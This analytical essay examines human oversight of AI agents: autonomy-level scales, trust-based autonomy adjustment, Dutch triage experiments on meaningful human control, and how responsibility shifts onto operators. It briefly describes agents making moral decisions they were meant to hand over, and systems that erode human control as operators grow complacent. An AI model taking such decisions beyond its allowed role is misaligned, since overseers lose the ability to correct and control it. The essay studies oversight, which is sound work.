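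Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate. To find an agent's level, a tester would run it without help, then repeat the task with more and more user involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5.

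This test partly undermines the separation of autonomy from capability. An agent working alone might fail because its designers made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough to finish the task, and the tester would record in both cases that it needed help. The success rate also gives little information about moral decisions. An agent that finishes a task alone may have done so by making a moral decision that it should have handed over, and the test would give it a higher level for that.

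Other scales use similar words in conflicting ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when someone calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads the work. A hospital that buys a "consultant" agent could get either arrangement.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a scale from 0 to 5 on which agents at level 3 decide when to return control to a person. Both the joint design and dynamic task allocation fit that description, but the person can take decisions back at any time in only one of them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles of Feng and colleagues in a method for rating the risk of a company's own agents, with stricter governance at higher levels. If a company gave the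 agent in a joint design a single role, the strictness of the controls would depend on whether the company based that role on the agent's ordinary work or its moral decisions.

### Setting autonomy by trust and moral consequence

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes varying the level of automation with the situation. It covers robots that work with people in dangerous settings such as search and rescue. Before a mission, the team would agree how much autonomy the robots have for each kind of task and what would change it. The level would depend on how much people trust the robot and how much is morally at stake.

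The robot would have to give up autonomy when trust is low and the moral consequences are serious, as with an unreliable drone flying near civilians. It could have full autonomy when trust is high and little is at stake, as when a slow rover maps an empty building. The decision is harder when trust is high but the moral consequences are serious. Webb and Hunt think some of these situations require more trust than a robot can or should have, so a person has to take over however well the robot has performed. They regard interpreting values in such situations as a human responsibility.

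In the firefighting task, this could mean a single agent with an adjustable threshold. The agent might hand over decisions with a moral sensitivity above 5.0 while the team trusted it, and above 3.5 after it had made a mistake. A person would still make some decisions, however much the team trusted the agent. Verhagen and colleagues' agents respond only to moral sensitivity, so neither would hand over more decisions after a run of mistakes.

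To adjust its autonomy during a mission, the robot needs a way to estimate how much people trust it. Webb and Hunt suggest several signs, such as how often people override the robot, how close they stay to it and where they look. In an experiment with 22 people who each worked with two robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The correlation doesn't show that movement indicates trust reliably enough to decide who should make a moral decision.

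Trust can also be mistaken. Few overrides may mean that a robot is doing well, or that its operator has stopped checking. A system that responded to few overrides by giving the robot more autonomy could therefore remove human control just when the operator had become careless. Webb and Hunt recognise the danger of too much trust and propose countermeasures such as warnings. A safer rule would reduce a robot's autonomy at once when trust is low, but increase it only after evidence of good performance.

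## Meaningful human control tested in simulated triage

Researchers at TNO tried to measure human control while people and agents worked together in the simulated hospital. Van der Waa and colleagues ran the first experiment in November 2020 with seven health professionals. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a second, run in February 2021 with 21 people from outside medicine. All five of its authors also worked on the earlier study.

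### Three measures of control

The researchers divide meaningful human control into three parts.

| Measure | Question | How the 2025 study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Does the person feel in control? | A questionnaire after each round, and the person's contentment with the decisions on four patients, shown to them again |
| Normative control | Do the team's decisions follow the guidelines? | The share of decisions that a medical expert considered compliant |
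| Moral control | Do the decisions match the person's own values? | A comparison of each decision with values the person had stated earlier |

The third measure covers choices that the guidelines leave open, such as between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. In 2021 van der Waa and colleagues suggested asking people whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. The later study replaced that question with a comparison that doesn't depend on people's opinion of their own team.

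None of the measures requires the person to take part in the work as it happens, so prior control could satisfy all three.

### The task

Participants played a doctor in a pandemic under "code black", the Dutch term for a shortage so severe that hospitals can no longer give everyone normal care. During the second experiment, many people in the Netherlands feared this was about to happen, and the public was hotly debating the rules for choosing between patients.

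In the second experiment, each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Unless a bed came free, at least seven patients had to go home. The participants did not know how many patients would come. Each patient's card had a photograph of a person who doesn't exist, a short life story, and details such as symptoms, fitness, age, profession and family. The guidelines were a simplified version of the official Dutch ones, which, for instance, give some priority to health workers infected on duty. Where the guidelines gave no answer, participants could decide for themselves.

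Everyone first did a round alone and then one round with each of the three 2021 designs: decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy. Dynamic task allocation differed between the two studies. In 2021 the agent proposed how to divide the patients between itself and the health professional, who could overrule it. In the later study the person assigned patients to the agent. The agent then passed back any whose scores were within 0.5 of each other, and alerted the person when a shortage of beds forced it to give someone less care than their score called for. The 2021 version relies on the agent to pick out the moral decisions, while in the later version the person does much of the sorting, so results for one may not apply to the other.

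### How answers about values became a triage rule

The agents in the last two designs needed a model of the person's values. In 2021 van der Waa and colleagues asked about age, medical profession, gender and having children. For each characteristic, the health professional could prioritize one group, the other, or neither.

The agent gave each patient a starting score of 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for moderate and 1 for mild. For each stated preference, it added 0.25 if the patient belonged to the favoured group and subtracted 0.25 if not. A final score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

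Suppose a doctor gives priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents.

| Patient | Severity | Preferences | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher, a man of 70 without children, severe symptoms | 3 | −1 | 2 | Ward |
| Nurse, a woman of 35 with two children, moderate symptoms | 2 | +1 | 3 | Intensive care |
| The same nurse with mild symptoms | 1 | +1 | 2 | Ward |

The severely ill man goes to the ward while the moderately ill nurse gets intensive care. Even with mild symptoms, she would score as high as he does. The published rule doesn't account for fitness or how many beds are free, so it would keep the man out of intensive care even if the unit were empty.

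Few doctors who answered the questionnaire would have intended this. It asked whom to prioritise but not by how much, and the researchers chose the figure of 0.25. If they had chosen 0.1, four preferences could move a score by at most 0.4. A severely ill patient would then never score below 2.6 and a moderately ill one never above 2.4, so the doctor's values would only affect the order of patients who were equally ill. By choosing the figure, the researchers rather than the doctor decided whether social preferences could outweigh medical need.

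The answers also affected how often the agent in dynamic task allocation found a tie and called the doctor. For a doctor with no preferences, all severely ill patients score 3, so they always tie when competing for the last bed. For a doctor with four preferences, severely ill patients can have any of five scores from 2 to 4. Ties become rarer, so the agent decides more of these cases without the doctor, although the stakes for the patients are the same.

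The later study used a different rule. Participants first said whether a characteristic should matter when intensive-care beds are scarce, and then in which direction. The agent also considered fitness. It averaged the five characteristics, so together they could move the score by at most 1, and it raised the thresholds to 3 for intensive care and 2 for the ward. Van den Bosch and colleagues give an example with two patients who both have moderate symptoms and low fitness. If the participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers, the agent sends a single 28-year-old male librarian home with a score of 1.2 and a married 62-year-old female nurse to the ward with 2.6.

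Under this rule, a moderately ill patient reaches intensive care only with the maximum on all five characteristics, but a severely ill patient can lose a place there very easily. For example, suppose a severely ill librarian is 65 and has average fitness, and the participant thinks that none of the four social characteristics should matter. The agent then uses the guidelines for age, which lower the patient's score by 0.1. This leaves a score of 2.9, so the patient goes to the ward.

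### What the health professionals said

Four of the seven professionals in the first study had done triage as health care volunteers, and three worked in a hospital. The group rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100, though two thought patients arrived too quickly. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

The participants rarely used the agents' explanations. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read", and another said that reading one explanation during supervised autonomy meant missing three other patients. When they did ask for an explanation, it was usually because the agent had disagreed with them. Afterwards they all called explanations useful, which suggests that whether people say they value explanations is a poor predictor of whether they will read them.

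Decision support was the most popular design, though the paper variously reports that three, five and all seven of the professionals preferred it. They felt most in control with this design, and felt that the agent supplied the statistics while they made the decisions. Yet many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had looked at each patient without any limit on beds. Of the designs tested, this one could most easily turn untrained people's opinions into the professionals' decisions.

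With dynamic task allocation, all the doctors valued the power to overrule the agent's division of the patients, and said it added to their sense of control. But most found it hard to keep an overview. Whenever the agent gave a patient an intensive-care bed, the doctors had one fewer, so they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. Two noticed that the agent followed their stated values and relied on it instead. One left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner.

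Supervised autonomy made all seven uncomfortable, largely because they could not overrule the agent. Some had little motivation to supervise it. The one professional who favoured this design did so only on condition that the person could overrule decisions. Several agreed that the agent had followed their questionnaire answers, but none felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control. One understood the agent's reasoning but didn't always agree with its decisions.

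These interviews are good evidence of how a design can feel to people who know the work and of problems designers might not expect, but they can't establish how common the reactions are. All the professionals also used the designs in the same order, ending with supervised autonomy, so some of their discomfort with it may have come from fatigue or from having just lost a power they had in the previous round.

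### The experiment with 21 lay participants

The second study quantified all three measures. Its participants had higher education and were 27 years old on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine. After completing a round alone, participants used the three designs in random order.

Overall, 54 per cent of decisions followed the guidelines. Compliance was highest when the person and the agent divided the patients, and second highest with decision support. It was lowest when the person worked alone, and the agent working alone did not do significantly better.

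People's ratings of their own control and their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between the designs. But they liked supervised autonomy least and found it the least believable. They also reported a lower moral load with it, meaning they felt less burdened by moral choices.

The abstract gives a stronger impression, stating that people who received advice or gave tasks to the agent felt more engaged, "were able to exercise more control" and complied better with the guidelines. The results support the claim about compliance. The claim about engagement has some support from ratings of how much people liked the task and from their remarks to the experimenter. But the ratings of control don't show that people had more control in those two designs. That claim is true only because the researchers built supervised autonomy so that nobody could intervene.

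The paper's conclusion also describes the measures of subjective control as sensitive enough to detect differences between designs. It cites differences in believability, engagement and moral load, as well as greater discontent at the agent's decisions, although the difference in discontent was not statistically significant.

A change in the questionnaire may be part of the explanation. The 2021 version had eight statements about control. The later study used nearly the same eight but counted only four as subjective control, two about overview and time pressure and two about whether care was well distributed. It used the other four to measure moral load. These covered feeling responsible for patients, facing inconclusive guidelines, making choices one would avoid in real life, and feeling uncomfortable with one's choices. Under the earlier grouping, half of the control questionnaire would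 have shown a difference.

That difference probably would not have been about control. Someone who reports no discomfort with their choices in supervised autonomy may not have made any choices. The four remaining statements are no better as measures of control, because none mentions it. A supervisor with nothing to do can keep an excellent overview and think that the beds went to the right people. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with little or no control over the agent could still agree that care was well distributed.

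The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the designs felt alike. The test used ratings from only 19 people, and if the designs did feel alike, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time. A larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

### Whether compliance shows control

Van den Bosch and colleagues explain the compliance results by saying that teams did best when the person had the final word, either directly or by dividing the work. But people who worked alone had the final word on every patient, and they complied least. If compliance measured control, they would have had the least control, even though they had no agent to control.

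The result may have more ordinary explanations. Everyone did the round alone first, so they had more practice by the time they worked with an agent. Dividing the patients also left each person with fewer decisions to make in the same time. The agent working alone gained nothing from the person's practice, and its rule sent some severely ill patients to the ward because they were 65. A better rule would have raised compliance under supervised autonomy without giving the supervisor more power.

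The measure also counts some careful decisions as mistakes. A participant might see that a severely ill but fit patient would probably survive on the ward, and save the intensive-care bed for someone sicker. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe many participants did this, accepting one violation of the guidelines now to avoid several later, though their data can't confirm it. Such a participant exercises a great deal of control but scores lower than one who applies the guidelines mechanically until the beds run out.

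Some violations were unavoidable because the expert, who had over 20 years' experience as an ambulance nurse, judged all 64 patient cards one at a time without knowing how many beds were free. For example, if the expert thought that 8 of the 16 patients in a round should have intensive care and nothing less, a team with three beds would commit at least five violations. Even a perfect team could then score only 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent. The real limit may be higher or lower, and without knowing it we can't say whether 54 per cent is good or bad.

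Comparisons between designs are less affected by this, since the four sets of patients were similar. More simulated patients also survived in the two designs with the best compliance. The results suggest that these lay participants and their agents did better together than either did alone. The researchers call compliance a weak measure that is related to normative control but doesn't prove it. They think systematic compliance would be more convincing if people could also explain their decisions.

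The participants were untrained and new to triage, so almost any sensible help might have improved their decisions. Experienced professionals might gain less, or might spot more of the agent's errors. The 2021 study didn't test either possibility, because it examined only how much control the professionals felt they had.

### Why the stated values predicted nothing

To measure moral control, the researchers gave each decision a score of +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them, and 0 if it was unrelated. For someone who favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0, and home −1.

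| Design | Average match with stated values |
|---|---|
| Person alone | −0.02 |
| Decision support | 0.12 |
| Dynamic task allocation | −0.22 |
| Supervised autonomy | −0.14 |

None of this differed reliably from zero across the whole experiment, so the stated values did not predict the decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no moral views about these characteristics, or that the cards were too abstract to stir any feeling. They favour a third explanation, that a few direct questions did not make participants think hard enough about their values.

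That may be right, but the last row of the table suggests that the scoring was also faulty. In supervised autonomy, the agent made every decision using a rule that contained the participant's stated preferences, so a working measure should have shown a positive match instead of a slightly negative one.

This is probably because the score ignores how ill people are. If a participant favours married patients and the agent sends home a married patient with mild symptoms, the score counts this as a violation of the participant's values. Yet hardly anyone who favours married patients would want them to have beds they don't need. People who use such preferences only to choose between equally ill patients, as the instructions intended, would have most of their decisions scored on something they didn't consider relevant. The experiment therefore can't show whether people's values influenced their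 decisions. A fairer test would include only choices between patients with similar medical needs.

### Other ways to measure values and control

Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend eliciting values through situations and dialogue instead of direct questions. A later American military research programme took a similar approach. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe a test with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers used each participant's decisions in written cases to estimate four attributes, such as how far someone puts their own safety first, or whether they would leave a patient to search for others. They then showed each participant the decisions of AI systems that matched these attributes more or less closely.

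People trusted a system more if it decided as they did, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. When they had to delegate to one system, they chose the one matched to them over an unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time. McVay and colleagues also report that the attributes predicted how people treated and evacuated casualties in virtual reality, but they don't give effect sizes. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar link between shared attributes and trust for decisions on which experts disagree.

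This result is more encouraging than the Dutch one because it suggests that well-chosen cases can reveal values that people act on. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the method of elicitation. The American experiment used trained participants and different attributes, and it measured trust or delegation, although people can willingly delegate to a system they have no means of stopping.

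Verhagen and colleagues' combined score for measuring control in firefighting includes a log of interventions, which the triage studies lacked. Because people find it hard to remember how a decision felt, Van den Bosch and colleagues propose reconstructing the situation, having the person make the decision again, and interviewing them about it. No replication of their experiment seems to have appeared.

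Better elicitation would also make conflicts between the measures easier to see. One of the four American attributes is how much a medic prioritizes casualties from their own unit. A system matched to a medic who favors their own unit would score well on moral control but badly on normative control, because the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first.

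## Whether the power to override makes a person responsible

When a hospital lets a doctor override an agent, it also gains someone to answer for the agent's decisions. The reasoning behind this is simple:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it and understood the situation well enough to do so.
2. A person who can override an agent could have prevented what it did, and understood the situation well enough to do so.
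3. Therefore, a person who can override an agent is responsible for what it does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### What responsibility requires

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility include a causal condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns what the person knew. Premise 1 contains both. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adds self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A supervisor having a seizure may have a working stop button and know that it is time to press it, but be unable to. A supervisor also lacks self-control in this sense if the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

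With self-control added, premise 1 is plausible, but it doesn't cover everyone who is responsible. A supervisor who gets drunk before a shift has no self-control when an accident happens, yet hardly anyone would excuse them. Devitt (2022), who writes about civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, makes a similar exception for knowledge. People who lacked important information are not to blame unless they kept themselves from getting it. A doctor who ignored a handover can therefore be responsible for what followed.

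A person can also be responsible without being to blame. A doctor who gives the last intensive-care bed to one of two equally ill patients is responsible for the other patient not getting it, but may have done nothing wrong. For Devitt, blame requires a fault as well as responsibility. The person may have intended the harm, foreseen it and done nothing (recklessness), or failed to consider that it was likely (negligence).

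An employer can give a doctor a duty to supervise by putting it in the job description. The doctor is then responsible for supervising, but the job description can't make them morally responsible for a decision they had no chance of noticing.

### When the person who can override has little control

Premise 2 is much weaker, because being able to override an agent doesn't guarantee understanding it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen when that understanding is missing. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

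One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, overriding the automatic safety system. More than a third of the core melted.

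These operators used their power to override, but they were acting on false information. Early news reports blamed human error. Yet the managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

Responsibility is less clear-cut in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

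Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so they probably bear some of the responsibility. She objects to a system that leaves nobody else to blame. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If an accident results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, only the pilot can be found at fault under those rules.

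Self-control matters most in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The safety driver appeared to be looking down until just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Whether the driver was responsible depends partly on whether an ordinary person could have stayed alert in that job.

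People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only when patients reported pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. This suggests that someone with a little information is easier to blame than someone with none. A hospital that adds a few indicators to a doctor's screen could therefore expose the doctor to more blame without giving them much more control.

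Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports a shift of responsibility onto the human teammate, which gives the idea some experimental support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in health care, where a chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine and a nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

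Van der Waa and colleagues warned that a wrongly applied team design could make the person an ethical scapegoat, but they didn't say what applying it wrongly would mean. These cases suggest that an organisation applies the design wrongly if it makes someone responsible for stepping in without giving them the information, time or working conditions to do so.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

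In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how much responsibility supervisors feel. In their experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos of flights by an autonomous delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather, a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

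One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it never greyed out the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash.

In this experiment, the AI improved people's decisions only when it left them one selectable action. People with one action also decided faster, but they felt less responsible for a crash than any other group. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt, so two were enough to preserve the feeling. However, people with two actions were no more accurate than people with six.

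Faas and colleagues attribute the loss of felt responsibility to the lack of a meaningful choice. Another possible reason is that participants given several actions made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so they had more avoidable crashes to feel responsible for. Participants given one action who always accepted it would have seen no crash until the last flight. The participants were also inexperienced and faced no real consequences.

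The people with one action did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the other groups did, so the responsibility they no longer felt did not simply pass to the developer. The findings about the AI itself are less clear. According to the abstract, ratings of its responsibility did not change, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

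No participant could have saved the drone on the last flight, so none met the causal condition for being responsible for the crash. Those who had several actions to choose from could still feel responsible, because they could imagine that a different choice would have worked.

Conversely, suppose a military system shows an operator one target, and the operator can approve the attack or refuse it. An operator who knowingly approves an unlawful attack is responsible for it, even if seeing only one target made it feel like the machine's decision.

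### Choices that exist only on paper

If two actions are enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could add a useless second action just to keep that feeling, which Faas and colleagues warn against. Sterz and colleagues call such actions "pseudo-options", because they only seem to give the person influence. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. The option to reject every action in the drone experiment was probably another, since doing nothing couldn't save the drone. People chose it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

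A person can have a real power to override even if they are reluctant to use it, as with a stop button that halts an entire production line. Many overrides at work are like this. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after each override may let a bad decision stand if they think they couldn't justify overriding it. A person in that position keeps some responsibility, but shares it with the employer who made overriding unattractive.

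Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies them to a doctor with an override button.

| Condition | What the person needs | How the doctor might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really change the outcome | The override takes effect only after the patient has been sent home |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the possible actions | The screen shows a moral decision as a routine assignment |
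| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | The doctor is exhausted at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks and do the job properly | The doctor wants a bed for a friend |

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Oversight is effective if the person also has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately rejects highly ranked applicants of colour is fully responsible, but their oversight is not effective.

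It follows that nobody can be an effective overseer without being responsible. This makes it harder for an organisation to use an overseer as a scapegoat. If a hospital claims that a doctor's oversight made its agent safe, it has to show that the doctor could have noticed and prevented the agent's mistakes. If the doctor couldn't have, the hospital's claim was false, and the hospital has to answer for making it.

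Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient to meet the conditions, because this varies between jobs. An investigator could use the conditions to decide what to ask about the Air France pilots and still be unsure whether the pilots understood enough.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

The power to override can also affect how people judge the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that most research finds people unable to do the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to use, and shift responsibility from the leaders who adopt the systems to the staff who operate them.

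*State v. Loomis* shows how oversight can make a system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the program if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

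After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect match by a facial recognition system, the companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

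Green's most far-reaching claim is that even perfect oversight would not be enough. If officers caught every false match, the police could still use facial recognition for surveillance that Green considers unjust, and critics would find that surveillance harder to oppose. This objection depends on a judgement about facial recognition itself, so someone who thinks the police should be allowed to use it under strict conditions will see better oversight as a benefit.

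*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends Green's criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to misleading environmental claims. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out that the law can reward companies for using the phrase. For example, some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may gain by giving a person a nominal role, whether or not that person improves any decisions.

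### Replies from defenders of oversight

Sterz and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to reject oversight before defining what would make it effective, and that the evidence is mixed. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Design can help too. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, the method was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. The drone experiment found no such benefit from narrowing people's options, so the method may not work everywhere.

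Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that bad oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. To address this, they propose dividing oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist could correct individual errors as they occur, a technical team could look for patterns and retrain the system, and a compliance officer could enforce legal requirements. The radiologist would then no longer have to make up for every weakness in the system.

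Layers of oversight can also make it easier for people to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk between two official overseers and concluded that the roles needed to be clearer. They also applied the framework to three other fields, but they tested whether it was feasible and useful, not whether it reduced harm.

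These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee machines, but they don't answer Green's worry that oversight legitimises systems nobody should use. The two sides are closer on what to do next. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions, but he wants public agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that people can actually oversee it, before the public approves its use. A defender of oversight could agree to this. People in experiments often fail to reject bad advice, so it is reasonable to expect organisations to prove that their oversight works.

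### Designers, deployers and commanders

The conditions of responsibility also apply to people who made their choices long before the harm occurred. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, so an organisation that deploys a system can be responsible together with the overseer.

Deployers often meet the conditions for responsibility better than the overseer does. A hospital's managers have weeks to decide how many agents a doctor supervises, when an agent has to call the doctor, and what appears on the screen. They can't know which patient an agent will fail, but they can find out how often it fails. If tests show that it misses a moral decision every few shifts and no doctor could be expected to notice the misses, the managers are responsible for accepting that rate.

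Designers usually understand the machine best, but it is harder to tell which of them is responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it becomes unclear who should answer for it. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example, because it involved several programmers as well as company executives. Designers may also not know how a customer will use their product. Responsibility for the hospital agent's rule about ties depends largely on whether the engineer told the hospital about the rule and whether the hospital asked.

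In the military, the obvious person to hold responsible is the commander. Devitt cites an argument that commanders need enough control over autonomous weapons to fulfil their legal duty to prevent violations by their forces. They have to understand what a weapon can and can't do, and limit where and for how long it operates. But commanders also depend on other people's choices. Devitt gives the example of engineers who spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and very little on protected objects. If the screen then shows a clinic as an ordinary building, the commander and an operator with a veto may both have no reason to stop the attack.

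Devitt gives three explanations for why soldiers harm civilians. "Bad apples" do it deliberately, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to make sound decisions. "Cooked apples" are good soldiers whose organisation has left them unable to decide well. Devitt fears that AI will create more cooked apples by pushing operators to follow its assessments, and that the public will then demand that those operators be punished.

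This argument builds on the work of Neta Crawford, who studies civilian deaths in war. Crawford distinguishes accidents from deaths that regularly result from an organisation's rules, training and procedures. She thinks militaries often wrongly treat these deaths as accidents, and that the organisation should bear moral responsibility for them. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. Devitt acknowledges the dispute but accepts Crawford's view as a starting point, noting that people blame companies for harm. An organisation can also change its rules and compensate victims, which an individual operator usually can't do.

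Holding the organisation responsible doesn't excuse an operator who knowingly approves an unlawful attack. Other operators may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress about having taken part in something they believe was wrong, even when they couldn't have prevented the deaths. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers use to reconstruct how people made difficult decisions. The answers could help a military find operators who feel responsible for decisions they couldn't influence, and those who no longer feel responsible for decisions they could influence.
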